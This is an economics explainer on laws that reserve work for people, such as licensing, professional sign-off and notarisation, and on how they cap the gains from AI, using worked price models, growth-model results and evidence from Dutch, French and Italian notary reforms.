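# Work reserved for people by law: notarisation, sign-off and mandatory human review of AI, and what they cost

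## What a legally required human step is, and when it is artificial

A legally required human step is a part of a task that the law requires a person to perform, approve, witness or attend before the task counts as done. Examples are a notary watching someone sign a deed and a doctor approving a nurse's treatment plan. Some of these rules protect the public, and others persist although few people would pay for the human step if it were optional. Both kinds cost money and can limit what AI may do, even when it does the task well.

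A simple example is a court motion, a party's written request for an order from the judge in a lawsuit. Software can draft one in seconds, but in a US federal court the draft has no force until the party's lawyer signs it, or the party does if there is no lawyer. However good the draft is, the court must strike out an unsigned motion unless someone promptly supplies the missing signature.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asked newspaper readers to imagine that everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. In *Human-by-Law*, Will Rinehart (2026) asks what good that is when a human lawyer still has to file the court motion. His objection is slightly too strong, since people may argue their own cases, but it holds for anyone who wants someone (or something) else to act for them. Rinehart then sorts the rules that favour humans by what they reserve for a person.

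| What the law settles | Rinehart's example | What a machine may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Surveying in North Carolina, where a federal court treated drone operators' maps and models as work for licensed surveyors | Help a licensed surveyor |
| Who must be present | Two crew members on a US freight train, where European countries have gone to one | Run the train with the crew aboard |
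| Who decides | A doctor, who must make the final diagnosis | Summarise the evidence and recommend |
| Who controls the machine | A pilot and copilot on a commercial flight | Much of the ordinary flying |
| Who bears responsibility | Corporate officers, who certify regulatory filings | Prepare the filing |

The categories overlap. A lawyer who signs a motion is both the person allowed to act and the person who answers for its contents. Several of the examples are also sign-offs, meaning required human steps in which a named person approves work done by someone or something else. The doctor's diagnosis and the officer's certificate are both sign-offs, but the doctor is there to judge, while the officer is there mainly to be held responsible. As machines improve, the case for a second judgment weakens, but people may want somebody to sue or dismiss as much as before.

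### Licences, rents and losses

Most research on required human steps concerns licences, the government permission a person needs to do a job lawfully. *Our Guild-Ridden Economy* (Kleiner, 2015) explains that once the government has set the qualifications, only licence holders may be paid for the work. Certification is weaker because it protects only a job title, and people without the title may still do the work. In a state that certifies interior designers but does not license them, anyone may plan a room for a fee. (US labour statistics use "certification" for credentials that private bodies issue.) Registration requires even less. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system in which workers must notify the state that they are practising but need no particular qualification.

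A licensed profession's scope of practice lists the acts its members may perform and under whose supervision. The list also works as a prohibition on everyone else. In health care, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, scope-of-practice rules make it illegal for people without the licence to provide similar services. The wording therefore matters a great deal. In the North Carolina dispute, the court had to decide whether making maps and models from the air was "surveying". It decided that it was, so the rule for surveyors also covered making them with drones.

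Three terms from economics describe what such rules can do to a market. Economic rent is pay above the minimum a person would accept to do the work, in this case because the law limits who may do it. If someone would witness a signature for $10 but charges $25 because few others may lawfully do so, $15 of the fee is rent, which passes from the customer to the witness. Rent-seeking is spending effort or money to win or keep a rent, typically through law. Deadweight loss is value that nobody receives because trades that would benefit both sides do not happen. Suppose a customer would pay $60 for a document that costs $5 to produce, and a compulsory signature adds $100. The customer goes without, and the $55 of benefit that the two sides could have shared is lost.

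### How many workers need a licence

Carollo and colleagues read US state and federal laws from 1870 to 2020 and recorded when each of more than 250 occupations came under regulation. The share of American workers in jobs that required a licence rose from about 5 or 6% in 1950 to 23% in 2020. Part of the growth came from the shift towards services, where licences were already common, but without new licensing laws after 1950, the share would have reached only about 12%. State certification and state registration each covered less than 1% of employment throughout the period.

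These figures count people in jobs that the law covers, whether or not they hold the licence. Surveys that ask workers directly give similar results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 21.6% of employed people have a licence. The share varies widely by occupation. It is 71.3% among health practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal work, but only 6.4% in computing and mathematics. Many people whose tasks software might take over therefore need a licence to work, while most people who write that software don't.

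*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) is the best comparison for other countries. It covers 44 countries, combining existing surveys with new ones in places that had no data, such as India and Argentina. Licensing ranges from 14% of workers in Denmark to 42.5% in India, and the typical country licenses about a quarter of its workforce. In an article on the same research, Hartley and Kleiner give 28% for the United States, almost 33% for Germany and 40.2% for South Africa. Licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. Some of that gap may be economic rent, and some may repay the training the licence requires.

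The Indian figure is less precise than its decimal place implies. Marginal Revolution's *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026) points out that the survey counts workers as licensed only if they report both holding a licence and needing one. Hartley and Kleiner drop people who report needing a licence they do not have, assuming they are confused. In India many of these people are probably working illegally, and including them would raise the figure. Other Indian workers may report that they don't need a licence because hardly anyone around them has one, which would lower the figure.

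Countries with more licensing tend to have lower output per person, larger informal sectors and weaker government. Hartley and Kleiner call this a correlation. Licensing might hold back growth, weak states might license more to try to raise quality, or some deeper feature of a country might produce both. Marginal Revolution goes too far in arguing that, because capable states such as Denmark and Sweden license so little, safety and quality cannot be the reason for licensing. Germany is also rich and well governed, and it licenses a third of its workers. The comparison does support the claim that a prosperous country can get by with far fewer licences than most countries have, but it doesn't show which ones to drop.

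### Why a law might require a person

The usual economic argument for such rules starts from the fact that buyers cannot judge quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem with used cars. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at three-quarters of *p*, so they refuse to pay *p*. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

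Adding a legal minimum to Akerlof's numbers shows what a licence might achieve. If the law bars cars below quality 0.5, then at a price of 1.5 the cars on offer run from 0.5 to 1.5. Their average quality is 1, which buyers value at exactly 1.5, so half of all cars can sell, where none could before. With a minimum of two-thirds, every car that meets it can sell at a price of 2, and those cars are two-thirds of the total. Raising the minimum further prevents trades that both sides want. A minimum of 1.5 leaves only a quarter of the cars in the market.

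The economist Hayne Leland found in 1979 that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, but that a profession which sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that hidden quality harms markets quite generally. But he found that a minimum standard may or may not help, so hidden quality alone does not justify a licence. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers as one remedy, alongside guarantees, brand names and chain stores.

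Harm to third parties is a separate reason, and it applies even when buyers are perfectly informed. A patient who picks a cheap, careless doctor may pass an infection on to neighbours, and a forged deed harms the true owner of the house, who took no part in the transaction. Buyers and sellers have little reason to pay to protect these people, and reviews and guarantees protect only buyers.

Licensing laws partly follow these reasons. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on how serious the consequences of error are and how much depends on the worker's decisions. Surgeons scored 2.35 standard deviations above the average occupation, and barbers 0.30 below it. Occupations with higher scores are more likely to require a licence, and states tended to regulate them earlier. Over time, licensing has spread to work where the case for protecting the public is weaker, partly because of lobbying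 by people already in the trade.

### The removal test

The removal test is one way to find out whether a particular human step is worth keeping. It involves making the step optional, or studying a place that already has, and measuring how many people still buy it and whether harm rises.

In the model that Carollo and colleagues use, when licence fees are small, a stricter requirement raises total welfare only if the extra amount consumers would pay for the better service exceeds the average cost of the extra training. By this test, a requirement that consumers do not value cannot raise welfare. But the model includes only workers and consumers of the service, so the test is reliable only where no one else is harmed, such as neighbours who catch an infection.

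House sales in New Jersey come close to a real test of doing without a lawyer. Buyers and sellers in the north of the state usually hire lawyers, but those in the south often complete the whole sale without one, leaving the paperwork to brokers and title companies. According to Justia's text of *In re Opinion No. 26*, a state committee decided that the southern arrangement amounted to practising law without a licence. The question reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1995, and the court let the practice continue, with conditions. The title insurer Stewart, which has an interest in sales without lawyers, quotes the court's finding that they had gone ahead "without any demonstrable harm to sellers or buyers" and apparently saved money.

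Many people skip the step and no harm shows up, but this result is less clear than it first appears. Northerners mostly paid for a lawyer and southerners often did not, although the same law covered the whole state, so demand must depend a good deal on local habit, or perhaps on the kind of property. Quimbee's brief on the same case notes that the broker always wants the sale to close, which often conflicts with the interests of the buyer and the seller. People who have heard mainly from the broker may not know what they are declining. A flaw in the title can also go unnoticed until the next sale, many years later, and until then it will not appear in a court record of complaints.

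The result also depends on which step is being tested. North Carolina reserves most of the work in a house sale for lawyers, including the title work. But according to the North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Beware Lawyerless Closings*, the state bar lets non-lawyers present the documents, collect the signatures and pay out the money. Whether a lawyer should be required may therefore differ from step to step.

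Where no one has removed a rule, buyers' behaviour can partly substitute for evidence from its removal. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied transactions on a large online platform for home improvement. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence, and some evidence suggested that they treated the two as substitutes. This evidence is fairly persuasive for painting and tiling but less so for electrical work, because a customer can judge the finish of a wall within a week but cannot see the wiring behind it.

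Low demand for an optional step does not prove the step worthless, because its benefit may go to third parties or to buyers who cannot notice it. The second half of the test is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if somebody counts the harm, and rare or slow harms are hard to count. Even a long trial may not settle the argument. Connecticut abolished its licence for manicurists in 1980, after a government review found it unnecessary, and restored it nearly 40 years later, in 2019. According to *Raising Barriers, Not Quality* (2022), a report from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, supporters of the new licence argued that it was needed to protect workers and consumers.

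Required human steps fall into three groups. The first is steps that people would pay for anyway, like the lawyer at a house sale in northern New Jersey. These buyers value the work, so a legal requirement changes nothing for them, but it binds everyone who would have chosen differently. The second is steps that prevent harm that the market would not prevent, because the harm falls on outsiders or because buyers cannot detect it. These steps can be worth having even if few people want to pay for them.

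Only the remaining steps are fully artificial, because few people would choose to pay for them and they prevent no detectable harm. Louisiana's licence for florists is probably one of these, since customers can see the flowers and a bad bouquet is unlikely to injure bystanders. Most cases are harder to classify, and a step's classification can change. A doctor's check on a program that often errs prevents harm, but it may prevent none once the program errs less often than the doctor, even though the law still requires it.

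## How one required step limits output and raises prices

Suppose a file takes 3 hours to prepare and 15 minutes to review, and the law requires a person to review it. Someone who does both jobs finishes a file every 195 minutes, or about two and a half in an eight-hour day. If AI makes preparation ten times faster, each file takes 33 minutes and output per person rises about sixfold. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, output rises 11.6 times. Once preparation takes almost no time, the person reviews all day and finishes 32 files, 13 times as many as before. Output per person cannot rise further, however good the AI becomes, because each file still needs 15 minutes of review.

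Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 for computers with many processors. If a share *p* of a job can be done *N* times faster, the whole job gets done 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times faster, which never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, where the slow part is the human thought needed for unfamiliar problems. The paper also mentions the well-known counterpoint that people with faster tools tend to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Taking on more work does little to get around the limit here, because every extra file needs its own 15 minutes.

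Once AI does the preparation, only quicker reviews or more reviewers can raise output. Cutting each review from 15 minutes to 10 would increase the daily total from 32 files to 48.

### What happens to the price

The effect on prices depends on how many people are allowed to review. Suppose buyers want *Q* = 8,000 − 20*P* cases a day, where *P* is the price in dollars. At $400 nobody buys, and each dollar off the price brings in 20 more cases. AI prepares a case for $1, and competition between AI suppliers keeps their price at cost. A review takes 15 minutes of a person's time, which would be worth $25 in other work. For now, assume the review has no benefit.

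Without a review requirement, a case costs $1 and buyers purchase 7,980 a day. If the law requires a review but anyone competent may become a reviewer, the price is $26, which just covers the AI and the reviewer's time. If only 100 people are licensed to review, they can handle 3,200 cases a day, and the price rises to $240, the point at which buyers want only that many.

| | No rule | Review required, free entry | Review required, 100 reviewers |
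|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | $1 | $26 | $240 |
| Cases a day | 7,980 | 7,480 | 3,200 |
| Reviewers' time | $0 | $187,000 | $80,000 |
| Value of trades that do not happen | $0 | $6,250 | $571,210 |
| Total loss a day | $0 | $193,250 | $651,210 |
| Rent paid to reviewers | $0 | $0 | $684,800 |

With 100 reviewers, the rule costs society $651,210 a day. Of this, $80,000 is the value of time the reviewers could have spent on other work. The other $571,210 is deadweight loss from the 4,780 cases buyers give up. Some of those buyers would have paid almost $240 for a case that costs $1 to produce, and others barely more than $1, so the average net benefit lost is $119.50 a case.

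Buyers pay the rent on top of this, but it is not a loss to society as a whole. Each case sells for $240 and costs $26 including the review, so $214 passes from the buyer to the reviewer. The total is $684,800 a day, or $6,848 for each reviewer beyond the $800 that a day of their time is worth elsewhere. The rent is a loss to society only to the extent that reviewers spend it on defending the rule.

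Comparing the last two columns shows that the requirement alone costs $193,250 a day and the shortage of reviewers adds $457,960, about 70% of the total. A legislature could keep the rule but eliminate the cost of the shortage, along with the rent, by licensing another 134 people. The existing reviewers would have a reason to object, since the first newcomer would lower the price by $1.60 and cost each of them about $51 a day.

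### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

A shortage of reviewers can also let them, rather than buyers, keep the savings from AI. Suppose that before AI, unlicensed assistants prepared the files for $150 each and the same 100 people reviewed them. Output was already 3,200 files a day and the price was already $240 per file, of which $65 was rent. AI then cuts the preparation cost to $1 per file. Buyers still pay $240, so the rent rises to $214 and the reviewers collect the whole saving of $476,800 a day.

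Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, expects the limited supply of licence holders to keep prices up across the licensed professions while the cost of producing the work collapses. A patient still needs a licensed doctor to prescribe and a bridge still needs a licensed engineer's signature, but AI does more of the work behind the signature. Lovén thinks the resulting rents will be politically unstable, which seems plausible because buyers can see what the same work costs without the signature.

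Lovén offers this prediction as an opinion, without price data, and it fails in two common situations. If entry is free, more reviewers arrive and the price falls to $26. If the licensed people previously prepared the files themselves, 100 of them would have finished only 246 files a day, at about $388 each, and AI would cut the price by more than a third without any new licences. Buyers therefore gain most when AI does work that the licensed person used to do, and may gain nothing when it replaces the assistants.

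High rents also give reviewers a reason to hurry. Someone who spends seven and a half minutes on a case instead of 15 can sign 64 a day and earn almost twice as much. If all 100 reviewers did this, 6,400 cases would sell at $80 each and most of the lost trades would come back, but the public would get a weaker, possibly worthless, check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle and outsiders can easily add to it. A strict rule may then limit output less than its wording suggests, because reviewers check each case less carefully.

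### When a review pays for itself

The calculation so far includes the cost of review but not the errors it prevents. If an error costs $5,000, a $25 review pays for itself when it lowers the error rate by half a percentage point (25/5,000 = 0.5%). If an error costs $500,000, preventing one error in every 20,000 cases is enough. Whether human reviewers reduce errors this much is an empirical question, but they can't prevent more errors than the software makes. If the software errs in fewer than one case in 200, even a perfect reviewer costs more than the $5,000 errors they catch.

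This break-even takes $25 as the full cost of a review, which is right only if reviewers are plentiful. Suppose that the software errs in 1% of cases, that reviewers catch every error, and that the errors harm outsiders, so buyers ignore them. Without a rule, about 80 errors a day would do $399,000 of harm. With free entry, the rule prevents that harm at a cost of $193,250. With only 100 reviewers, it costs $651,210, which is more than the harm it prevents. The software would have to err in about 1.6% of cases before even a perfect review justified the rule. A dispute over the value of a profession's review may therefore be about how many people the profession admits.

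The break-even test requires a measured error rate. As a rule of thumb, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes dividing 3 by the error rate at which skipping review becomes acceptable, and requiring about that many clean audits on the same kind of task. A threshold of 0.5% would require 600 cases without an error. If the true rate were 0.5%, a clean run of that length would occur only about one time in 20. At $25 each, the audits would cost $15,000. Even audits ten times as thorough and expensive would cost less than a single day of compulsory review with free entry. The audits would need to catch errors reliably, because missed errors make the software look safer than it is.

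### Weak links in a whole economy

Delays in one market matter more if other industries depend on its output. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study this problem for automation in general. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. For a list of separate tasks, and leaving out a term for general productivity, their production function is:

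*Y* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, *a*ᵢ is the task's weight, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one task with another when relative prices change. If one task's price falls by 1% relative to the rest, firms increase their relative use of it by about σ%. When σ is below one, this increase is smaller than the fall in price, so the task's share of their spending falls. Plenty of one task then cannot make up for a shortage of another, and the literature calls the scarce tasks weak links.

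For two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If each task produces 1, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output to 10 raises the total to only 1.82, and raising it to 1,000 brings the total to just under 2. Total output stays below 2 unless the second task also improves. With an elasticity of one, there would be no ceiling, and the thousandfold improvement would multiply total output by about 32.

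That ceiling assumes that the second task's output stays the same. Suppose people split their time equally between the two tasks. If they all moved to the second after AI took over the first, its output would double and the total would reach 4 instead of 2. Jones and Tonetti's model includes this movement, since automation concentrates labour on the tasks that remain. Licensing restricts it, because an assistant whose work AI has taken over cannot start signing files until the state permits it. A licensed weak link is therefore harder to strengthen than an unlicensed one.

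Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, mainly because studies of how easily machines replace labour find low values. They also point out that the share of income paid for computers in US private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though a chip holds about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. One would expect this pattern with an elasticity below one.

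If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become infinitely productive and the others don't change, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy. Machines that were infinitely productive at all of it would add about 19% to output at their preferred elasticity.

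### The two simulations

Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, and simulate two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Infinite income is a result of the equations and a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy. These estimates are still changing; in January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the first scenario's gain by 2060 at 19%.

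The exception for essential human tasks is the part most relevant to laws that reserve work for people. Suppose that 5% of tasks can never be automated and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output rises about 3.6 times at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining 5%, which they assume is 0.5% a year. A legal requirement would have the same effect if the step were essential and the law never changed. In the slow simulation, this would hardly matter for 75 years, because the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same until then. In the fast one, it makes a very large difference within a few decades.

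The same paper's historical analysis is also relevant to the cost of such rules. Jones and Tonetti find that if the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates, 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity growth here means the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Better machines would have helped only with the tasks they already did, and the remaining tasks would have limited total output.

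I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. The loss is 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% with 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti also measured automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated at different dates. When they halve the automation rate it gave, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and they report no figure for lost growth. The thought experiment freezes automation everywhere, while licensing laws reserve only some tasks.

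Their theory suggests that the cost of a single rule grows over time. Firms replace people with machines when the two cost the same, so they save money only later, as the machines improve faster than the people. A rule that blocks the switch therefore costs almost nothing in its first year. But if machine productivity grows 3.6 points a year faster than human productivity, the machine would be about twice as productive relative to a person after 20 years. A review of the rule soon after its adoption would probably miss most of the cost. The loss starts immediately, however, when AI can do work for $1 that used to cost $150.

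### Technical and legal weak links

The weak links Jones and Tonetti describe are mostly technical. They expect that people will probably still do some work for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises a later article by Jones, adds slow organisational and political change as another possible constraint.

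In real cases, demand for people often comes partly from the work itself and partly from a legal rule. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to the many tasks radiologists do besides reading scans. That may well be right, but the law also requires a doctor to make the final diagnosis, so we can't tell from this case how much of the demand comes from each.

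Critics reply that technical weak links may disappear much faster than the model implies. Responding to the January version, Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

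The blog Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, after which the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy. It forecasts that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of Jones's updated slides. This forecast depends heavily on its date for capable robots. But the complaint about the data is fair, since the series that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023 and so capture little of AI's recent effects.

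If the critics are right, legal weak links matter more, because companies can direct research at improving a robot's hands, but research can't give software a surveyor's licence. The faster technology removes the other constraints, the larger the share of the remaining delay caused by rules. In the earlier file example, the 15-minute review is a small part of the job when preparation takes 3 hours, but nearly all of it when preparation takes a minute.

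### When checking is scarce without a law

Dropping a legal requirement may not remove the bottleneck, because buyers may still need someone to check the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human checking will limit what AI adds to the economy even where no law requires it. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying it depends on the expert's pay and experience and on how long a mistake takes to come to light. Software can flag a faulty line of code in milliseconds, while a bad investment may go unnoticed for years.

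Where automation and checking are both cheap, firms use AI and check its work. Where automation is cheap but checking is too expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI anyway, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also doubt that having a second AI check the first solves the problem, since it may miss the same errors. Their argument is a reason for caution about the worked market example, where 15 minutes is assumed to be enough to find an error. If a mistake shows up only years later, like a flaw in the title to a house, the law can't ensure that the person it requires to sign has really checked the work.

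When the law requires review, the shortage of reviewers raises the price to $240 and stops 4,780 cases from going ahead, whereas without the law those cases go ahead and many receive no check. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the share checked. If automatic tests cover a share *m* of the checking, the share checked is *m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity ÷ human work needed), up to a maximum of one. With 7,980 cases, capacity for 3,200 and no automatic tests, people check 40%. If automatic tests cover a fifth of the checking, the share checked rises to 52%.

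Partial checking can be much better than a ban on unchecked work. At an error rate of 1% and $5,000 an error, each unchecked case has an expected loss of $50, while the average missing trade is worth $119.50, so letting those cases through would do more good than harm. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because their production equation assigns no value to unverified AI work. That is reasonable for a system whose failures could be catastrophic, but too strict for routine files that are right 99 times in 100.

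Gan also models how much human work remains. A share *e* of a job is execution, which means producing a first version, and the remaining 1 − *e* is evaluation, which means judging whether that version is right. Each unit of output needs *H* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*r* of human labour. Here *s* is the human input that execution still needs, which falls as AI improves, and *r* is the fraction of evaluation that stays human however good AI becomes. Gan assumes that *r* is above zero because nobody can fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility for a judgment. In the file example *e* is 12/13 and *r* is 1, so *H* falls from 1 to 1/13 as *s* falls from 1 to 0, which gives the same limit of 13 times. If the law let software do four-fifths of the review, *r* would be 0.2 and the limit would be 65 times.

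Gan treats *r* as the same in every occupation but acknowledges that licensing and liability can make it vary. The evidence that AI is already shifting people from execution to evaluation is weak. Employment has grown more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations since 2012, and Gan finds no break in that pattern after 2022.

Both papers raise a longer-term problem. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI prepares the files, fewer beginners get the practice. In Gan's model, the number of experienced evaluators stays the same until the smaller groups of beginners become senior, then shrinks in proportion. If half as many people entered, the 100 reviewers would eventually fall to 50, who would pass 1,600 cases a day at $320 each. Gan has not tested this prediction. Other researchers' payroll data show a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations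 exposed to AI, but Gan's own test of entry-age employment found no effect. A licence that requires years of supervised practice could make the shortage worse, because AI would do much of the work trainees used to practise on.

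## Notarisation: what is bought, who must buy it, and what reform did

Notarisation is a required step in which a human official confirms that a document is genuine. In most of the United States, a notary checks the signer's identity and charges a few dollars. In much of continental Europe and Latin America, by contrast, a notary is a legally trained official who drafts the document and vouches for it, and the number of notary posts is often limited.

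### What each kind of notary does

An American who signs a deed before a notary traditionally appears in person and shows identification. The notary compares the person with the photograph, asks whether they are signing willingly and looks for signs of confusion or pressure. The person signs, or confirms that an earlier signature is theirs. The notary then completes, signs and stamps a certificate. The notary doesn't check that the deed is correct or that the bargain is fair, and a notary who is not a lawyer may not give legal advice.

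State law caps the fee for an ordinary notarisation, such as $10 in Florida and $15 in California. Becoming a notary takes little training and the country has millions of them, so notaries earn hardly any economic rent. The main cost is the signer's time. If the errand takes 40 minutes and the signer's time is worth $30 an hour, that time costs $20, twice Florida's maximum fee.

Federal law partly shows what happens when notarisation becomes optional. Since 1976, someone who needs a sworn written statement for a federal matter has usually been able to sign a declaration "under penalty of perjury" instead of visiting a notary. Lawyers in federal courts now use these declarations routinely, which suggests that they saw little value in the notary's stamp. The same reasoning does not apply to deeds, because the threat of a perjury charge is unlikely to deter someone who is stealing a house.

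The American check can also become a formality. Before 2010, employees of mortgage companies signed thousands of foreclosure papers a month without reading them, and notaries certified signatures they had not witnessed. The requirement remained in force but did little to stop the practice. In 2012, five large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

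A German house buyer gets much more from a notary. The notary looks up the seller's ownership and any mortgages in the land register, drafts the contract and sends it to both sides. At the signing, the notary reads the whole contract aloud and explains it. Afterwards the notary applies for a register entry that protects the buyer, tells the buyer when it is safe to pay, informs the tax office and applies for the change of ownership. One notary acts for both sides and must be impartial.

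Countries differ in how much they require notaries to do. According to Schmid (2012), Slovenia requires a notary only to certify the signatures on the deed that transfers a house. Dutch notaries must draft that deed, and German ones must also draft the sale contract that precedes it. Schmid traces the continental system to a French law of 1803, under which the justice ministry appointed notaries to a limited number of posts and fees were fixed. By 2007, about 21 of the 27 EU countries had notaries of this kind, according to *Real Estate Conveyancing in 5 European Union Member States* (Murray 2007).

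Limited posts and fixed fees make economic rent likely. Lee (2007), in *Transaction Costs, Conveyancing Services and Markups*, estimated that Bavarian notaries' markups on property work were 53 to 116% above a competitive benchmark. If that is a percentage on top of a competitive fee, a service worth €1,000 would cost between €1,530 and €2,160. Lee's method infers the strength of competition from the number of firms in markets of different sizes. It normally assumes that firms open wherever they can make a profit, but the Bavarian state decides how many notaries there are, so the range is rough.

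### The Dutch reform of 1999

The Netherlands removed many of these controls on notaries but still required house buyers and company founders to use one. A new Notary Act, which took effect in October 1999, phased out fixed fees and let qualified candidates open an office with an approved business plan instead of waiting for a vacancy. The reform was therefore aimed at the shortage of notaries, the larger source of loss in the worked market example.

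According to *Liberalisation of the Dutch notary profession* (Kuijpers, Noailly and Vollaard, 2005), the policy made the Dutch profession one of the least regulated in Europe. Its effect on competition was harder to detect. *Competition and quality in the notary profession* (Nahuis and Noailly, 2005) measures competition in two ways. The first compares the profits of efficient and inefficient offices, which differ more when customers can easily switch. The second, like Lee's measure, compares the number of offices with the size of the market.

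On the first measure, competition increased after 1999, but in 2002 it was not significantly different from its 1996 level. Both findings can be true if competition had weakened just before the reform. The lack of change was clearest within local markets, and the national results were more mixed. The last controls on fees for house sales also stayed in place until 2003, after the comparison ended. New notaries were bound to enter slowly too, since each needs a specialised law degree and years of supervised work.

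The old fee scale had made expensive house sales subsidise wills and other family work, so when notaries could set their own fees, expensive sales became cheaper and family work became more expensive. Van den Bergh and Montangie, in *Competition in Professional Services Markets*, conclude from the Dutch reform, and from England's decision to end solicitors' monopoly on house sales, that deregulation does not guarantee lower prices. Their article rests partly on a study that notaries' federations commissioned, but the conclusion fits the Dutch evidence. Ending a cross-subsidy can be an improvement even if the average bill stays the same, because each customer then pays closer to the cost of the work.

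The best evidence on quality comes from mistakes that customers cannot see. The Dutch land registry records every correction to a deed, and the government's economic research bureau (CPB, 2006) used these records to compare towns that had one notary with towns that had several. In 2003, notaries without local competitors made fewer errors than those with competitors, whereas in 1995 they had made, if anything, more. The bureau interpreted this as some loss of hidden quality since the reform, but it could not say what caused the loss because it had found no increase in competition.

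This point favours the notaries, but only to a limited extent. A correction shows that someone made a mistake and that someone caught it, so the figures can't be used to tell how many owners lost money. The Commissie Evaluatie Wet op het notarisambt, the official committee that evaluated the Act, devoted a chapter to strengthening supervision and discipline. Better supervision addresses hidden errors directly, without bringing back fixed fees. Dutch notaries may still set their own fees and, under certain conditions, choose where to practise, according to *Notaries, junior notaries and assigned notaries* by the KNB, their professional body.

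### France opened posts, and Italy briefly dropped the notary

A French law of 2015 increased the number of notaries but left their fees regulated. The government's first map of places where candidates could set up freely provided for 1,650 new notaries. The ministry received about 30,000 applications and had to draw lots. One person could apply in several places, so there were fewer candidates than applications, but so many applications are hard to explain unless the posts paid much more than the candidates' other options. The reform provides little evidence of how competition affects prices, because the state continued to set them.

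Italy went further for "innovative start-ups", a legal category with tax advantages. From 2016, founders could form one online with a standard template and digital signatures, without a notary. More than 3,000 companies used this route, though many other founders still went to a notary. The notaries' national council challenged the decree that allowed this, and in March 2021 Italy's highest administrative court annulled it, partly because EU company law requires either an official check before registration or a formal deed. Italy has since allowed online formation again, but with a notary on video.

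The Italian episode only partly tests what happens when the notary requirement is removed. It shows demand for skipping the notary when a company needs nothing unusual. But the court decided the case on legal grounds, and nobody seems to have compared fraud or later disputes between companies formed with and without a notary. The founders who skipped the notary were also unusual, in that they were comfortable with digital signatures and often advised by an accountant.

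### The 2007 comparison of European countries

The European Commission had meanwhile ordered a much broader comparison of conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property. The Commission lists a centre at Bremen University as the leader of the study. Its two main annexes are a database of transaction costs and an index of how strictly each country regulates the work. According to EUbusiness' *EU conveyancing services market*, the main result was that consumers in deregulated systems had more choice and on average paid less, with no loss in quality. The market was worth about €17 billion a year, so cutting its cost by 3% would have saved about €500 million annually.

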